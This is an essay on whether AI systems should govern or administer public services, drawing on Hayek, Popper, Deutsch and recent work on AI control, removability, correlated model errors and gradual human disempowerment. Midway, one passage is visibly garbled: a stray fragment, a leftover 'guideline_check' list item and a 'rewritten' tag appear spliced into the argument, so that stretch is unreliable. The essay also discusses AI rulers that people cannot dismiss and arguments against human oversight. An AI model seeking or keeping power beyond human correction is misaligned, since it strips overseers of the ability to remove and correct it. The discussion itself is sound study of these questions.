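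A modern housing office has the same problem when its form for recording how many people live in a flat has no box for the tenant who spends three nights a week at her sister's to look after the children. An AI system could instead read her own description of the arrangement or ask her a further question. It would still have to work out a payment from her answer, and she might reasonably not want the housing office to know where she sleeps.

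*AI's Use of Knowledge in Society* (Brynjolfsson and Hitzig, 2025) makes the most developed argument that AI changes the knowledge problem. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig think AI makes local knowledge easier to move by digitising old records, learning skills from observing experts at work, and finding patterns that nobody on the spot had noticed. Hayek's shipper knew about half-empty journeys that a distant executive could not, but a large retailer with live sales and delivery data may now know more than the shipper does. AI also lets managers at headquarters monitor more places at once.

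Their mathematical model shows how much the second effect could matter. A chain might have 100 cafés whose managers, working alone, can get half the payoff from extra effort that they would get together with headquarters. If headquarters can keep track of only 20 cafés, coordination must multiply the payoff from effort by more than about 7.6 for central ownership to be certain to be better. If AI lets headquarters keep track of all 100, the threshold drops to about 1.5. The model is simple, and one of its assumptions is that the gain is the same whichever cafés headquarters coordinates. Brynjolfsson and Hitzig also accept that AI may struggle with rare situations and unusual tastes, though they expect such cases to become a smaller part of the economy.

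The economist Avi Goldfarb doubts that the knowledge will flow only towards the centre. In a café chain, headquarters handles marketing and supply and often has the rarer skills, while the franchise manual already covers much of the café manager's job. In *Artificial intelligence and decentralization*, Goldfarb suggests that AI could give a café owner those headquarters skills and let her leave the chain. He also has reservations, with good reason, about drawing conclusions about command economies from a model of a firm. A retailer's computers plan deliveries using prices that suppliers and customers have agreed to, and if the plan is bad, customers go to another shop. A national planner would have no such prices or rival shops unless it kept markets.

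### OGAS and Cybersyn

The two best-known attempts at computer planning both ended before they could test whether a computer can plan a national economy. In 1962 the Soviet computer scientist Viktor Glushkov proposed OGAS, a network with a centre in Moscow, up to 200 regional centres and as many as 20,000 terminals in factories and offices. It would have sent economic data around the country in real time, and Glushkov hoped it would eventually replace money with electronic accounts. He estimated that it would cost at least 100 billion roubles and promised savings of five times that over fifteen years. On 1 October 1970 the leadership refused to fund the full network. The finance minister saw it as a threat to his ministry because it would have given a rival agency control of the data. The government built local information systems instead.

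Chile's Project Cybersyn was smaller and got further. From 1971, the British management scientist Stafford Beer and a Chilean team linked state-owned factories to a computer in Santiago by telex, a network of typewriters. Factories sent in daily figures on supplies, output and absent workers, and software looked for unusual changes. The factory heard about a problem first, and higher levels heard only if the factory had not fixed it in time. During a strike by truck owners in October 1972, officials used the telex machines to find out which goods were short and where, and kept supplies moving into the capital with about 200 trucks. The military coup of September 1973 ended the project.

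This was a success for central communication in an emergency, when the goal was obvious and everyone could name the missing goods. It doesn't show that the government in Santiago could have planned the whole economy. The team had modelled only about twenty factories by the end, probably because an engineer had to visit each one, trace how work moved through it and learn from the operators which figures mattered. Collecting local knowledge was slow even when the people who had it were willing to help, though AI could make those visits much cheaper.

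### A simulated contest between planner and market

Since no country has tried planning with modern AI, *Testing Centralized and Polycentric Computational Planning* (Fernández Salguero, 2026) compared planning and markets in a simulation. Each artificial economy had 150 sectors, ten regions and 140 firms. In the planned version, a central planner estimated demand, with an average error of about 3 per cent, then calculated what every sector should produce, giving priority to essential goods. In the market version, firms responded to profit margins and prices moved with shortages over ten rounds. A third version, the "meta-market", was a market with smoother prices and larger reserves. A separate program scored each result on eleven kinds of loss, including unmet need, inequality, corruption and pollution, under many weightings.

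The planner won every time, with an average loss over the first ten economies of 0.10, against 0.31 for the market and 0.27 for the meta-market. It also won in a hundred further economies. In a simulated fuel crisis, 8 per cent of essential demand went unmet under the planner and 78 per cent under the market. A program that searched for conditions in which the planner would lose to the meta-market found none.

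Fernández Salguero does not treat this as evidence that planning works better, because of how the simulation was set up. It assigned firms to sectors at random, and in a typical economy 61 of the 150 sectors had no firm at all. In a real market, one would expect rising prices to draw firms into those sectors, but in the simulation no firm could move in, however high the price rose. The planner also received a correct table of what each sector needs from the others, along with every sector's capacity, while the firms had no such table and did not have to buy their inputs. The planner's score for violating people's rights was fixed at zero. Despite the paper's title, the simulation did not include a polycentric system, in which regional planners, councils and firms would share authority.

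Hayek objected that nobody can give a planner that table. The simulation starts by giving the planner one, so it shows only that the sums are easy. The core calculation for 2,600 sectors took less than a hundredth of a second. A test of Hayek's objection would need a planner that builds its own table from the reports of firms that make mistakes and have something to gain by lying, and a market where firms can enter an empty sector.

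### Facts that appear only when people choose

In a 1968 lecture, *Competition as a Discovery Procedure*, Hayek argued that competition is worth having because nobody knows the result in advance, as with a race or an exam. A planner that had collected every existing fact would still lack the facts that competition brings out. For example, before anyone offers a prefabricated flat for rent, there is no record of how many tenants would prefer one, and the tenants themselves may not know. The cheapest way to build it may not exist until two firms try to undercut each other.

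The AI company Thinking Machines made a similar argument in July 2026. It wrote that central planning fails "not because of insufficient intelligence" but because productive knowledge is tacit, local, short-lived and private to the people who gained it by working. DBx (2026) quotes the passage from The Wall Street Journal on the blog Cafe Hayek, and adds that AI can no more replace markets than an abacus can. That goes too far about collecting data, since AI can do things there that an abacus can't, but it is more reasonable about facts that don't exist yet.

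A planner could try to discover such facts by experiment. An AI system could build twenty prefabricated flats in each of ten towns, see who chooses them, and predict demand elsewhere. It might run more trials than a market would and abandon the failures sooner. But the trials are informative only if tenants can turn the flats down and inventors can try ideas that the planner thinks are bad. The more of this freedom a planner allows, the more its economy resembles a market. Cockshott and Cottrell accept part of this argument. In their scheme, shoppers choose freely, and the planners make more of any product that sells for more than the labour in it would justify. Shalizi thought any workable plan would need such feedback, but he knew of no proposal that would provide feedback as rich as a market's without being a market in disguise.

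People also need a reason to find things out. In Brynjolfsson and Hitzig's model, a café manager who owns her shop works harder to learn what the neighbourhood likes, because the knowledge would still earn her money if she broke with the chain. She loses that reason if headquarters owns the shop and can copy whatever she learns. *AI, Human Cognition and Knowledge Collapse* describes a related danger in a theoretical model, where people who work out their own problems also add a little to what everyone knows. That shared knowledge may shrink if AI advice replaces their effort. A planner could therefore weaken the habits that produce the discoveries it relies on.

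An AI ruler need not be a central planner. It could avoid much of Hayek's objection by leaving bread, clothes and most housing to markets, as most governments do. The objection also applies to human planners, who lack the same facts and have less time to read the ones they have. It therefore counts much more against central planning than against replacing ministers with machines.

Markets can't supply all the facts a government needs, either. Prices reflect what people will pay, so a tenant with no money has almost no effect on the price of flats, however badly she needs one. Housing benefit exists partly for this reason. A minister or an AI that sets it has to find out what she needs in some other way, and it matters whether she can object when they get it wrong.

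## The objection that rulers must be removable

A tenant who thinks her housing benefit is too low can vote against the government that set it. Many critics of machine rule think this power matters more than how well the government decides. They can accept that a machine would be well informed and well intentioned, because it would still make some mistakes, as every ruler does, and nobody could remove it from office.

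### Popper's question

The philosopher Karl Popper gave this objection its classic form in *The Open Society and Its Enemies* (1945), a defence of democracy that he wrote as his contribution to the war against Hitler. He asked how people could organise their institutions so that bad or incompetent rulers couldn't do too much damage, as NZ Skeptics' *Popper's Theory of Democracy* (2023) recounts. Political thinkers since Plato had instead asked who should rule, and their answers had included the wisest, the workers and the majority.

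Popper (1987), in *On the Theory of Democracy*, divided all states by whether people can get rid of the government without bloodshed. He called states where they can democracies and the rest dictatorships, but thought the names unimportant. By this test the kingdom of Denmark was a democracy and the German Democratic Republic was not. In his view the people don't rule anywhere, since governments and officials do. The people of a democracy can, however, dismiss the government, and this power affects ministers even before anyone uses it. Ministers who can lose office have a strong incentive to keep people content, which disappears once they know they are safe. The same incentive underlies the economist Amartya Sen's claim, cited in the Stanford Encyclopedia of Philosophy, that no independent democracy with a relatively free press has had a substantial famine.

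"An aligned AI" is one more answer to the question of who should rule. Alexander asks people to find a ruler good enough to trust with everything, and Popper would have asked what they could do if they chose wrongly. He might also have opposed letting them choose such a ruler at all. *Rules for revolution and the use of force* (2010) reproduces his principle that a consistent democratic constitution should exclude only changes that would endanger its democratic character. Handing power to a machine ruler is such a change, so under this principle a parliament could not lawfully do it even if most voters agreed.

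### Deutsch on removing policies as well as leaders

Popper based his politics on his view of science, as the Internet Encyclopedia of Philosophy's *Karl Popper* explains. Scientists can't prove that a theory is true, but they can test it and give it up when it fails. The physicist David Deutsch takes the parallel further in *The Beginning of Infinity* (2011). Policies, like theories, are guesses about what will work, and some of them will always be wrong. He would therefore judge a system of government much less by how well it picks good leaders than by how easily people can discover that a leader or policy is bad, persuade others, and remove that leader or policy without violence.

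In an extract in *Part of Every Bad Political Doctrine in History* (2011), Deutsch argues that the old question is dangerous because people who believe the right ruler is in place treat opposition to that ruler as opposition to what is right. A country could easily fall into this habit with an AI that experts had certified as benevolent, because anyone who disagreed with it would look either mistaken or ill-intentioned.

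In a 2021 interview on the podcast Conversations with Tyler, Deutsch said that correcting errors is much more important than getting things right at the start. He was criticising libertarians who already know what society they want in a hundred years, but the criticism applies equally to Alexander's fifth version. He also explained why the most creative person in the world doesn't get extra votes. The rules for settling a dispute can't depend on knowing who is right, since that is what's in dispute. Deutsch sees no fundamental difference between humans and an AI with fully general intelligence. By his reasoning, such an AI would be entitled to one vote, as Einstein was.

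### Exit, voice and self-correcting institutions

The blogger who posted the extract from Deutsch objects that democracies are very good at removing bad leaders but terrible at getting rid of bad policies. He would add the power to leave, which the economist Albert Hirschman analysed in *Exit, Voice, and Loyalty* (1970). People unhappy with a firm, a school or a state can leave, which Hirschman called exit, or stay and complain, which he called voice. Exit is quick, but managers learn from it only that something is wrong. They can learn what is wrong from complaints, but complaining takes effort and works only if the managers have a reason to listen.

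Exit can also weaken voice. Hirschman had watched Nigeria's state railway stay bad despite competition from lorries. The customers most likely to fight for better service had moved their goods to the roads, and their departure didn't hurt the managers because the government covered the railway's losses.

Under machine rule people could still complain, and an AI system could read every complaint, but they could not make it act. They could leave only if another country was governed differently and would let them in. A tenant who depends on housing benefit is among the people least able to move abroad. If copies of the same system governed every country, nobody could escape it by moving. A supporter of handover could partly answer this by proposing several competing machine rulers, with open borders between their countries.

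The historian Yuval Noah Harari makes a related argument in *Nexus* (2024), a history of information networks. He values institutions with strong "self-correcting mechanisms", meaning regular ways to find and fix their own mistakes. For example, Americans abolished slavery using the amendment procedure in their constitution, whereas the Ten Commandments take slavery for granted and have no such procedure. *A Way with Words, Part 3* (2024) quotes Harari's definitions of a dictatorship as a centralised information network without strong self-correcting mechanisms, and of a democracy as a distributed network that has them.

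Dictatorships therefore have two weaknesses, which Philosophy Now's *Nexus by Yuval Noah Harari* summarises. More information flows to the centre than anyone there can handle, and nothing corrects the harmful mistakes that follow. AI might solve the first problem. According to Democracy Digest, Harari wrote in a 2018 article for The Atlantic that democracies usually outperformed dictatorships in the late twentieth century because they were far better at processing information, and that AI might change which of them is more efficient. But an AI that could process everything sent to the capital would not provide a way to correct mistakes. The Philosophy Now reviewer thinks it could make matters worse, because if AI displaced every other source of information, people would have no way to learn what it didn't know.

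The economist Pierre Lemieux reaches a similar conclusion, though he has a much lower opinion of democracy. He writes on Econlib that he can easily imagine an AI state being more efficient than present governments, for instance at controlling its budget. He also thinks citizens don't control the state now, since a typical individual has no influence on it. But he doubts that an AI government could reproduce democracy's main advantage, which is the chance to throw out "the rascals" when they harm a large majority. He mentions that people might be able to unplug the machine. If they could, it would be an administrator rather than a ruler, and most of his objection would disappear. His wording also implies that a government that harms only a minority may be quite safe from removal.

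### Fewer mistakes against slower correction

Lemieux's concession raises the question of how much efficiency would make up for the loss of removal. Stabroek News' *How can we minimise misrule?* (2016) describes Popper's aim as reducing both the likelihood of misrule and its consequences when it occurs. Supporters of machine rule mostly talk about the likelihood. The comparison of the careless and the careful government took account of both, and it rests on a formula that works for any ruler:

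yearly harm = mistakes per year × harm per mistake per year × correction time

To illustrate with invented figures, suppose a human government makes 50 mistakes a year. Each costs £10 million a year until the government corrects it, which takes two years. At any time the country has 100 uncorrected mistakes, which cost it £1 billion a year. Now suppose a machine ruler makes only ten such mistakes a year but takes 16 years to correct each one. The country eventually has 160 uncorrected mistakes at any time, which cost it £1.6 billion a year.

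If the mistakes are equally harmful, the machine ruler does less harm only when

machine's correction time ÷ human correction time < human mistakes per year ÷ machine's mistakes per year

With a fifth as many mistakes it can take up to five times as long, which here means ten years.

People might take a long time to notice that handing power to a machine was a mistake. Suppose the machine ruler corrects every inherited mistake on its first day, but its own uncorrected mistakes then build up by ten a year. For the first ten years, they would do less harm each year than the human government's mistakes would have. The machine's total harm since the handover would exceed the human government's only after about 21 years. A country that added up the results after fifteen years would conclude that machine rule had worked.

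The formula assumes that an uncorrected mistake does the same harm every year. But some mistakes get worse, as when a family falls behind on the rent, loses its home, and then a parent loses their job. Others do less harm over time as people find ways around a bad rule. The table compares the same two governments, varying only how the harm changes from year to year.

| Harm from an uncorrected mistake | Cost of a year's mistakes, human government | Cost of a year's mistakes, machine ruler | Machine's break-even correction time |
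|---|---|---|---|
| Falls by 20% a year | £0.90 billion | £0.49 billion | No limit |
| Stays the same | £1.00 billion | £1.60 billion | 10 years |
| Grows by 10% a year | £1.05 billion | £3.60 billion | About 7.5 years |
| Grows by 30% a year | £1.15 billion | £21.8 billion | About 5.7 years |

If people adapt quickly, the machine ruler does less harm than the human government however slowly it corrects its mistakes, because the total cost of a mistake never exceeds £50 million. If harm grows by 30 per cent a year, a ruler that takes 16 years to correct a mistake would have to make about one ninety-fifth as many mistakes to do as little harm as the human government.

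Averages can also hide most of the harm. Suppose there are ten mistakes. Nine cost £1 million a year and last one year, while the tenth costs £91 million a year and lasts twenty. The average mistake costs £10 million a year and lasts 2.9 years, so the formula gives a total harm of £290 million, but the actual total is £1,829 million. In any government, the costliest mistakes could plausibly last the longest, because rulers have staked the most on their largest policies and give them up last.

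Nobody has measured either ratio for a machine ruler. A machine that corrected its mistakes as fast as Bartlett expects would easily outperform the human government, but how fast it could correct them depends on the kind of mistake.

### Mistakes about means and mistakes about goals

A government makes a mistake about means when its policy fails to achieve its goal, and a mistake about goals when it achieves something that people have good reason not to want. Suppose parliament wants fewer evictions, but a new housing rate causes more of them. An AI system that checks the eviction figures daily would detect this and could change the rate within weeks. Bartlett's optimism is reasonable for mistakes about means.

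Suppose the goal is that no tenant should spend more than a third of her income on rent, and the system achieves it by moving tenants to cheaper flats in towns forty miles away. One man loses the neighbours who did his shopping, and a mother no longer lives near the grandmother who looked after her children while she worked. The rent figures would not reveal either problem. The system could start collecting data on this kind of help, but someone would first have to object that it matters, and people would still disagree about how much extra rent it is worth.

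text's absence of any, so none needed fixing.
- The claim about training data and objectives is now its own sentence, which keeps the sentence before it short.
</guideline_check>

<rewritten>
In *The Public and Its Problems* (1927), the philosopher John Dewey wrote that the person who wears a shoe knows best that it pinches, even if the shoemaker knows best how to fix it. *Toward AI That Understands Self and Others* (2026) similarly argues that an AI system may detect more errors than people do, but that this gives it no right to decide which errors count. What it detects also depends on its training data and on the objective its developers chose. Eric Schmidt, a former chief executive of Google, is enthusiastic about AI as a tool of government but rejects rule by algorithms for much the same reason. He thinks it repeats the mistake of government by experts, treating every political decision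 as technical when many are compromises between competing values.

The two kinds of mistake overlap. Officials with something to hide may supply false figures about means, so it may take a whistleblower to expose even a technical failure. A machine ruler could also learn a good deal about goals by asking people, perhaps by interviewing every tenant each month, which no ministry could afford. But it would choose the questions and decide how much weight to give the answers, and tenants who thought the weights unfair could only tell it so in the next interview. The answers would also conflict, since tenants and taxpayers want different things. An election settles what the government will do for now, without establishing who is right, and the losers can try again.

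In the formula, a machine ruler's advantage in avoiding mistakes may be large for mistakes about means but small or absent for mistakes about goals. A mistake about goals could also last indefinitely, because the policy would keep meeting its target.

### How well removal works in practice

A government passes Popper's test as long as its people can replace bad rulers without violence. Kuypers points out that bodies which decide peacefully can still be slow, wasteful or poorly informed, and democracies can persist in a mistake for decades. In 1986 the United States Congress set the same minimum prison sentence for five grams of crack cocaine as for 500 grams of powder cocaine. The federal sentencing commission recommended ending the difference in 1995, but Congress refused, and did not cut the ratio from 100:1 to 18:1 until 2010. Most of the people sentenced were Black, and many lost the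 right to vote when they were convicted, so they could do little to unseat lawmakers.

Popper knew that a majority can be tyrannical, and imagined people under six feet tall voting to make everyone over six feet pay all the taxes. He was less realistic in hoping that democracies would make small changes, study the results, and keep or repeal the changes accordingly. *Popper on social engineering* (2012) calls him naive about how well governments, even democratic ones, can evaluate what they have done. Healy and Malhotra's finding that voters reward disaster relief but not preparation suggests that politicians can even learn the wrong lesson from voters' power to dismiss them.

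These failures would be decisive only if the alternative did better. Zhang (2025), in *Nirvana AI Governance*, warns against comparing a real option with an ideal one. Zhang argues that AI's imperfect reliability is not enough to justify calls for human oversight, and that people tend to forgive human errors more readily than algorithmic ones. The warning applies equally to critics who compare a real AI with an ideal parliament and to supporters who compare a real parliament with a fully aligned AI. For the removal argument to hold, democracies need only correct their mistakes faster than a ruler nobody can dismiss, by a large enough margin to outweigh the AI's smaller number of mistakes.

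An election also gives only a rough measure of what voters think, because they get one choice between a few parties to express their opinion of hundreds of policies. Coalitions make the result even less clear. Popper complained that under proportional representation a party can lose its majority and still govern with the help of a small partner, so he preferred two large parties that voters can clearly punish. On the Dwarkesh Podcast, Deutsch made a similar complaint about the United States, saying that its checks and balances spread responsibility so widely that nobody is ever to blame, whereas the British system concentrates blame on the government. He thinks no country fully meets Popper's standard. The courts and second chambers that can block a bad policy also make it harder for voters to tell whom to dismiss.

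Courts, auditors and newspapers can correct errors far more precisely than elections can. A court can strike down one clause of a housing formula and leave the rest in force. But a ruler who has nothing to fear from ignoring a court may ignore it. The power to dismiss the government is useful partly because it gives ministers a reason to heed these other checks.

Voters can also vote away their power to remove rulers. Project Syndicate's *Democracy without Democrats* raises the case in which voters remove leaders who believe in democracy. If the successors don't, they may never hold another free election. Lock-in is therefore possible under human government too, though human dictators eventually die and a machine ruler might not.

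A wise ruler might not need anyone to oppose it. An AI system has no career to protect, and it could set other systems to search for faults in its policies, though it is uncertain whether it would find them without opposition. The philosopher Joseph Raz's theory of authority seems to leave room for such a ruler. Under this theory, an authority is legitimate if people act better on the reasons they already have by following it than by relying on their own judgement. They don't need to understand its reasoning, only to assess its record. Rost (2026), in *Cognitive Comparability and the Limits of Governance*, replies that they must be able to assess the record independently, which becomes difficult if the ruler is far more capable than they are. Rost argues that checks that used to be independent then begin to fail together, because they all depend on people's ability to oversee the ruler.

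Popper's test requires less of people than this. Voters don't have to follow a finance minister's reasoning to know that they can no longer pay the rent. The test helps much less with harm that builds up slowly or has a cause they can't trace. Self-correction has a different weakness, which is that more careful checking won't find a fault in the standard a ruler uses to judge its own work. Checking against the same standard would only make the housing system that moved tenants forty miles away better at moving them.

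### Self-government for its own sake

If being able to remove rulers is valuable only because it reduces harm, a machine ruler with a good enough record would defeat the objection. Some hold the separate view that a people should govern itself even if a machine would govern it better.

One argument for this objection is that knowing best doesn't give anyone the right to command. Rost notes that the philosopher David Estlund calls the contrary belief the "expert/boss fallacy". A doctor may know far better than a patient what she should eat, but that doesn't entitle the doctor to lock her fridge. The legal philosopher John Danaher applied Estlund's reasoning to software in *The Threat of Algocracy* (2016). He argued that public decisions lose legitimacy as governments rely on algorithms that limit people's opportunities to take part in the decisions and understand them. Governments could restrict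 the software or try to help people keep up with it, but Danaher doubted that either would succeed without sacrificing other things people value. His argument also counts against some forms of machine administration even if people can dismiss the system, since they may still be unable to follow its decisions.

A second argument relies on the philosopher Philip Pettit's definition of freedom as the absence of domination. Someone dominates another person by having uncontrolled power to interfere in that person's life, even without using it, so a slave with a kind master is still unfree. By this definition, a perfectly benevolent machine ruler would make people unfree. Rost tests a superintelligent authority with limited powers against six standards for legitimate government and finds that it fails four. Better institutions might fix two of the failures, but Rost sees no such solution for the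 other two, which are domination and citizens' inability to understand the reasons for the machine's decisions.

The political scientist Robert Dahl had a more practical objection to rule by the wise. He thought no group of people had ever shown the knowledge and virtue it would require. A superintelligent AI might have the knowledge. Rost points out that people who agree with Dahl must therefore decide whether they object to such rule in itself or only to humans exercising it.

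In *Spitting in the Face of Glaude*, the essayist Jack Despain Zhou (2026) objects in principle to Alexander's suggestion that people might ask a godlike AI to arrange the universe as it sees fit. "I do not consent", he writes. With a daughter about to be born, he doesn't want a future "of someone else's design" for her. He wants a future in which people can perfect themselves, and thinks an AI that solved all their problems would take that away.

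Zhou also argues, without relying on the value of self-government, that perfect alignment is impossible because there is no single will for an AI to be aligned with. In his view, each person, like each society, is a coalition of wills that struggle for control, and no settlement lets them all win. A permanent settlement would therefore create permanent losers, who would be right to reject it. If he is right, nobody could meet Alexander's condition that the AI be fully aligned. Alexander could reply that he needs only a ruler whose compromises are better than the ones people reach now. That reply won't satisfy people who object to losing permanently, though it works for those who judge governments by their results.

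Brennan rejects the whole approach. In *Against Democracy*, for The National Interest, he calls it silly to treat the right to vote as a badge of dignity and recommends choosing whichever system works better. A person who picks a bad sandwich harms only herself, but a majority that picks a bad policy imposes it on dissenters, children and foreigners. This is a strong reply to anyone who compares a nation's freedom to an individual's. The outvoted minority doesn't govern itself in any obvious sense, and a family made homeless by a foolish law would take little comfort in knowing the law was democratic. Still, a minority in a democracy can hope to become part of a majority, while under machine rule everyone would be as powerless as the outvoted and would lack that hope.

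A people might also choose machine rule freely, which looks like an act of self-government. John Stuart Mill argued in *On Liberty* (1859) that nobody should be free to sell himself into slavery, because he would be using his freedom to abandon it. A nation that voted for machine rule would do the same, and would also give away the freedom of people not yet born. Whether that is worse than leaving them a badly run country depends on how badly run it is. Few people would give up the vote to get housing claims processed faster, but many more might do so to prevent a war that would kill their children.

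## The case for machine administration that people can dismiss

Supporters of machine administration think it would bring most of the benefits of automation with much less risk than a handover, because people could switch off or replace an AI system that served them badly.

In the invented comparison of two governments, the machine ruler made ten mistakes a year to the human government's 50, but did more harm because each mistake took 16 years to correct instead of two. If people supervised an AI administrator that made ten mistakes a year, and still corrected each one within two years, it would do £200 million of harm a year, compared with the human government's £1 billion. Even if its supervisors caused ten more mistakes a year by overruling it when it was right, the total would be £400 million.

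People also would not have to prove in advance that the system was benevolent, because they could dismiss it if it turned out to be unsound. If it was sound, the country would have wasted some money on supervision. But the calculation assumes that people would find and reverse mistakes as quickly as they did when they ran the housing office themselves, and most objections to machine administration are objections to that assumption.

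### Who wants people to stay in charge

Dario Amodei's answer to the charge of handoverism amounts to a version of this position. Castro reports that Amodei wants AI to remain subject to "legitimate democratic processes" but is more open to automating particular tasks. According to Mills (2026), in *Anthropic CEO pushes back on Axios reporting on AI and free will*, Amodei thinks it "clearly desirable in many cases" to give AI more freedom in work such as driving a car or designing a cancer drug. He might slow or stop automation that threatened too many jobs or let AI develop more powerful AI by itself. His view leaves room for a system that decides housing claims, provided elected politicians can overrule it.

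Amodei's competitors have given similar warnings. In November Sam Altman, OpenAI's chief executive, called a gradual handover a "terrible idea", and The Straits Times reports that Meta's Alexandr Wang has given such warnings too. Amodei complains that rival executives repeat slogans about human control "without actually doing anything different in their products".

Some critics doubt Amodei too. Williams thinks it is reasonable to infer from his writing that he supports a handover. Lovely (2026), in *Dario Amodei Has a Funny Conception of Democracy*, objects that building machines to replace people, which nobody voted for, is incompatible with democratic control. Lovely also cites an old Anthropic slide, disclosed in a lawsuit, that described the company's vision of a better world as a "utopia ruled by god in a box". However, Mowshowitz, who thinks Anthropic has no good plan, checked Amodei's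 denial and found it consistent with his other public statements. But a company can sincerely oppose machine government and still come to depend on machines. Anthropic said that Claude was already writing over 90 per cent of its code in September.

Boaz Barak's idea for how people might stay in control, as Mowshowitz describes it, is to use AI to monitor AI, and to keep trustworthy systems far enough ahead that untrustworthy ones never become strong enough to endanger the world. Barak expects people to lose control quickly on the present path. His scheme needs a cap on the rate of progress, and he doesn't know a good way to set or enforce one.

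OpenAI's leaders propose "evolving" limits on superintelligence and would require developers to demonstrate sufficient safeguards before going beyond each new threshold of capability. The blogger Stephen Downes calls this a fancy way of saying there are no limits. He is right that an evolving limit restrains nobody until someone sets a number. The safeguards requirement could stop a developer, but only if someone else judges the safeguards.

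### Designs for dismissal and reversal

The simplest design is a fixed term. Parliament might appoint an AI system to run housing benefit for four years, after which its authority would lapse unless parliament voted to renew it. The people who wanted to keep the system would therefore have to win a vote, rather than those who wanted to remove it. This would help with mistakes that hurt many people slightly, such as a small underpayment to casual workers, because nobody would have to organise a campaign to get the system reviewed. For more urgent harm, the law could let a petition from, say, a tenth of tenants force a recall vote.

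The rules the system had written would stay in force after its dismissal, so they need expiry dates. American experience suggests that expiry dates work only when legislators know what they are renewing. Congress set 16 surveillance powers in the Patriot Act of 2001 to expire at the end of 2005, then made 14 of them permanent. It repeatedly renewed one of the other two, which the government was secretly using to collect Americans' phone records in bulk. Congress ended bulk collection only in 2015, two years after the contractor Edward Snowden exposed it.

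A rival AI system from a different maker can catch errors that come from one company's training data or methods. Suppose the main system decides a million claims and gets 2 per cent of them, or 20,000, wrong. A second system with the same error rate decides every claim separately, and officials examine those on which the two disagree. If their errors are unrelated, both will be wrong on only about 400 claims, though officials will have to read about 39,000 disagreements. If the second system repeats half of the first one's errors, this check will miss 10,000 wrong decisions.

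AI systems tend to share errors. Elliot Kim, Avi Garg, Kenny Peng and colleagues (2025) compared more than 350 models in *Correlated Errors in Large Language Models*. On one set of test questions, when two models were both wrong, they gave the same wrong answer 60 per cent of the time. The more accurate models had highly correlated errors even when different companies had built them. A rival system is still worth having, but it can't replace other kinds of checks, such as visiting tenants.

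Competing suppliers also make dismissal practical, because a ministry can't dismiss its only supplier when rent is due on Monday. In *The Political-Economic Risks of AI*, the economist Jean-Paul Carvalho (2025) fears that the supplier could have the stronger threat, because a few dominant AI companies could in effect go on strike against a whole country by denying it critical software. OpenAI argues that competition gives people choice and helps to prevent such a concentration of power. This works for a government only if a competitor could take over quickly, so the ministry would need to own its records and rules in a form that another system could use, and to practise the switch.

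Regional trials catch policies that fail in practice before the whole country adopts them. Suppose a new housing formula will either save £10 million a year or waste the same amount. A one-year trial in a twentieth of the country limits the waste to £500,000, but if the formula is good, the trial delays £9.5 million of savings. If a bad formula adopted without a trial would last five years, the trial is worthwhile when the formula has more than about a 16 per cent chance of being bad. If officials would withdraw a bad formula after one year anyway, that chance would have to be above 50 per cent. Trials are therefore most useful where correction is slow. They can miss harm that takes longer than the trial to appear, or that appears only at full scale, such as landlords across the country raising rents in response to the formula.

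A right to appeal to a person is meant for cases the rules didn't foresee, such as a tenant who spends three nights a week at her sister's. European Union law already gives people a right to human intervention in many fully automated decisions that seriously affect them. The reviewer needs the original documents, enough time and the authority to change the result, but welfare offices have often failed to provide these. Appeals also don't help people who give up. They do more good if the tribunal publishes the patterns it finds, because one tenant's successful appeal can then lead the ministry to correct a thousand similar claims.

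All of these designs depend on people who could still run the service without AI. A housing office might have some staff decide a random sample of claims from start to finish without AI, and switch the system off in one district for a week every year. According to Mowshowitz, the AI safety organisation Apollo Research wants governments to receive reports on how far AI companies have automated their own work. A ministry could publish a similar figure for its own work, which would at least show how much its staff would have to take back if it stopped using AI.

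### Why the power of dismissal may fade

Reviewing a decision takes less skill than making it, and people learn to review well by having done the work. There is some evidence that the skill fades quickly. In *Endoscopist Deskilling Risk after Exposure to Artificial Intelligence in Colonoscopy* (2025), Krzysztof Budzyń, Marcin Romańczyk, Diana Kitala and colleagues studied examinations that experienced doctors carried out without AI at four Polish clinics, before and after the clinics introduced it for other examinations. The doctors found precancerous growths in 28.4 per cent of patients before and 22.4 per cent after. The study was not a randomised trial, so a change in patients or workload may explain part of the fall.

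Airline pilots are a more encouraging case. Stephen Casner, Richard Geven, Matthias Recker and colleagues (2014) tested 16 of them in a simulator for *The Retention of Manual Flying Skills in the Automated Cockpit*. The pilots' manual flying skills had mostly survived years of automation, but they had more trouble keeping track of where the aircraft was, deciding what to do next and recognising failed instruments. If officials are similar, a yearly drill would need to have them practise setting a rate or noticing that a formula has gone wrong, rather than processing claims.

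Officials may also stop using a veto they still hold. Suppose an official reviews 1,000 of the system's decisions, of which 20 are wrong. She catches ten of those but also overrules 5 per cent of the 980 correct ones, which is 49. About five in six of her interventions are mistakes, and the office ends up with 59 errors instead of 20. A sensible manager would tell her to approve everything. The office could avoid this by having her send doubtful cases for a second examination instead of overruling the system herself. The count also gives every error equal weight, although one of the ten she caught might reveal a fault in the formula that affects thousands of people.

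Competition adds outside pressure to hand over control. The OpenAI employee known as roon observes that organisations, whatever their original goal, converge on "giving more of oneself" to AI. If one army waits for a general to approve each strike and its enemy doesn't, the first army may soon stop waiting. Ball expects much AI policy to be made during a series of overlapping emergencies, which is when governments are most likely to skip a trial or renew an expiring power without reviewing it.

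The pressure is much weaker in some fields than in others. A country that takes a week longer than its neighbour to decide housing claims won't lose a war or its export markets. Governments have tolerated slow courts for centuries because people value what the extra time makes possible. Machine administration could therefore be stable in housing benefit but unstable in defence, finance or AI research, and losing control in those fields might be enough to lose control of the rest.

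*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit et al., 2025) argues that people could lose their influence everywhere without any AI trying to seize power. States and markets serve people partly because people vote and choose what to buy, but also because they need people to work, pay taxes and fight wars. A government funded by taxes on wages has a reason to keep workers healthy and educated, and one whose soldiers might refuse to fire on a crowd has a reason to consider what the crowd wants. If AI does the work and the policing, both reasons weaken, even though people keep the legal right to vote. Losses in one area can speed up losses in another. For example, companies that no longer need workers can use their profits to lobby for laws that favour those companies.

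Carvalho goes further, arguing that once rich and powerful people no longer depend on everyone else's labour, they have an incentive to undo reforms such as public education and no incentive to support a basic income. People who can't compete with AI may also invest less in learning and have fewer successful people to learn from. He considers this outcome unlikely but catastrophic, and sees competition policy as a critical tool for preventing it. He thinks the pressing question is who controls the people who control the AI. Their power is a problem for machine administration even if dismissal works perfectly, because an obedient system would also remove the clerks and police officers who might have refused a minister's unlawful order.

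Oil states offer a partial precedent, since many governments that live off oil instead of taxes have little need for their citizens' consent. Yet Norway was a democracy before it found oil and has remained one. This suggests that a country with strong institutions can stay democratic even if its government no longer depends on its people for money. No government has yet stopped depending on its people as workers, officials and soldiers all at once.

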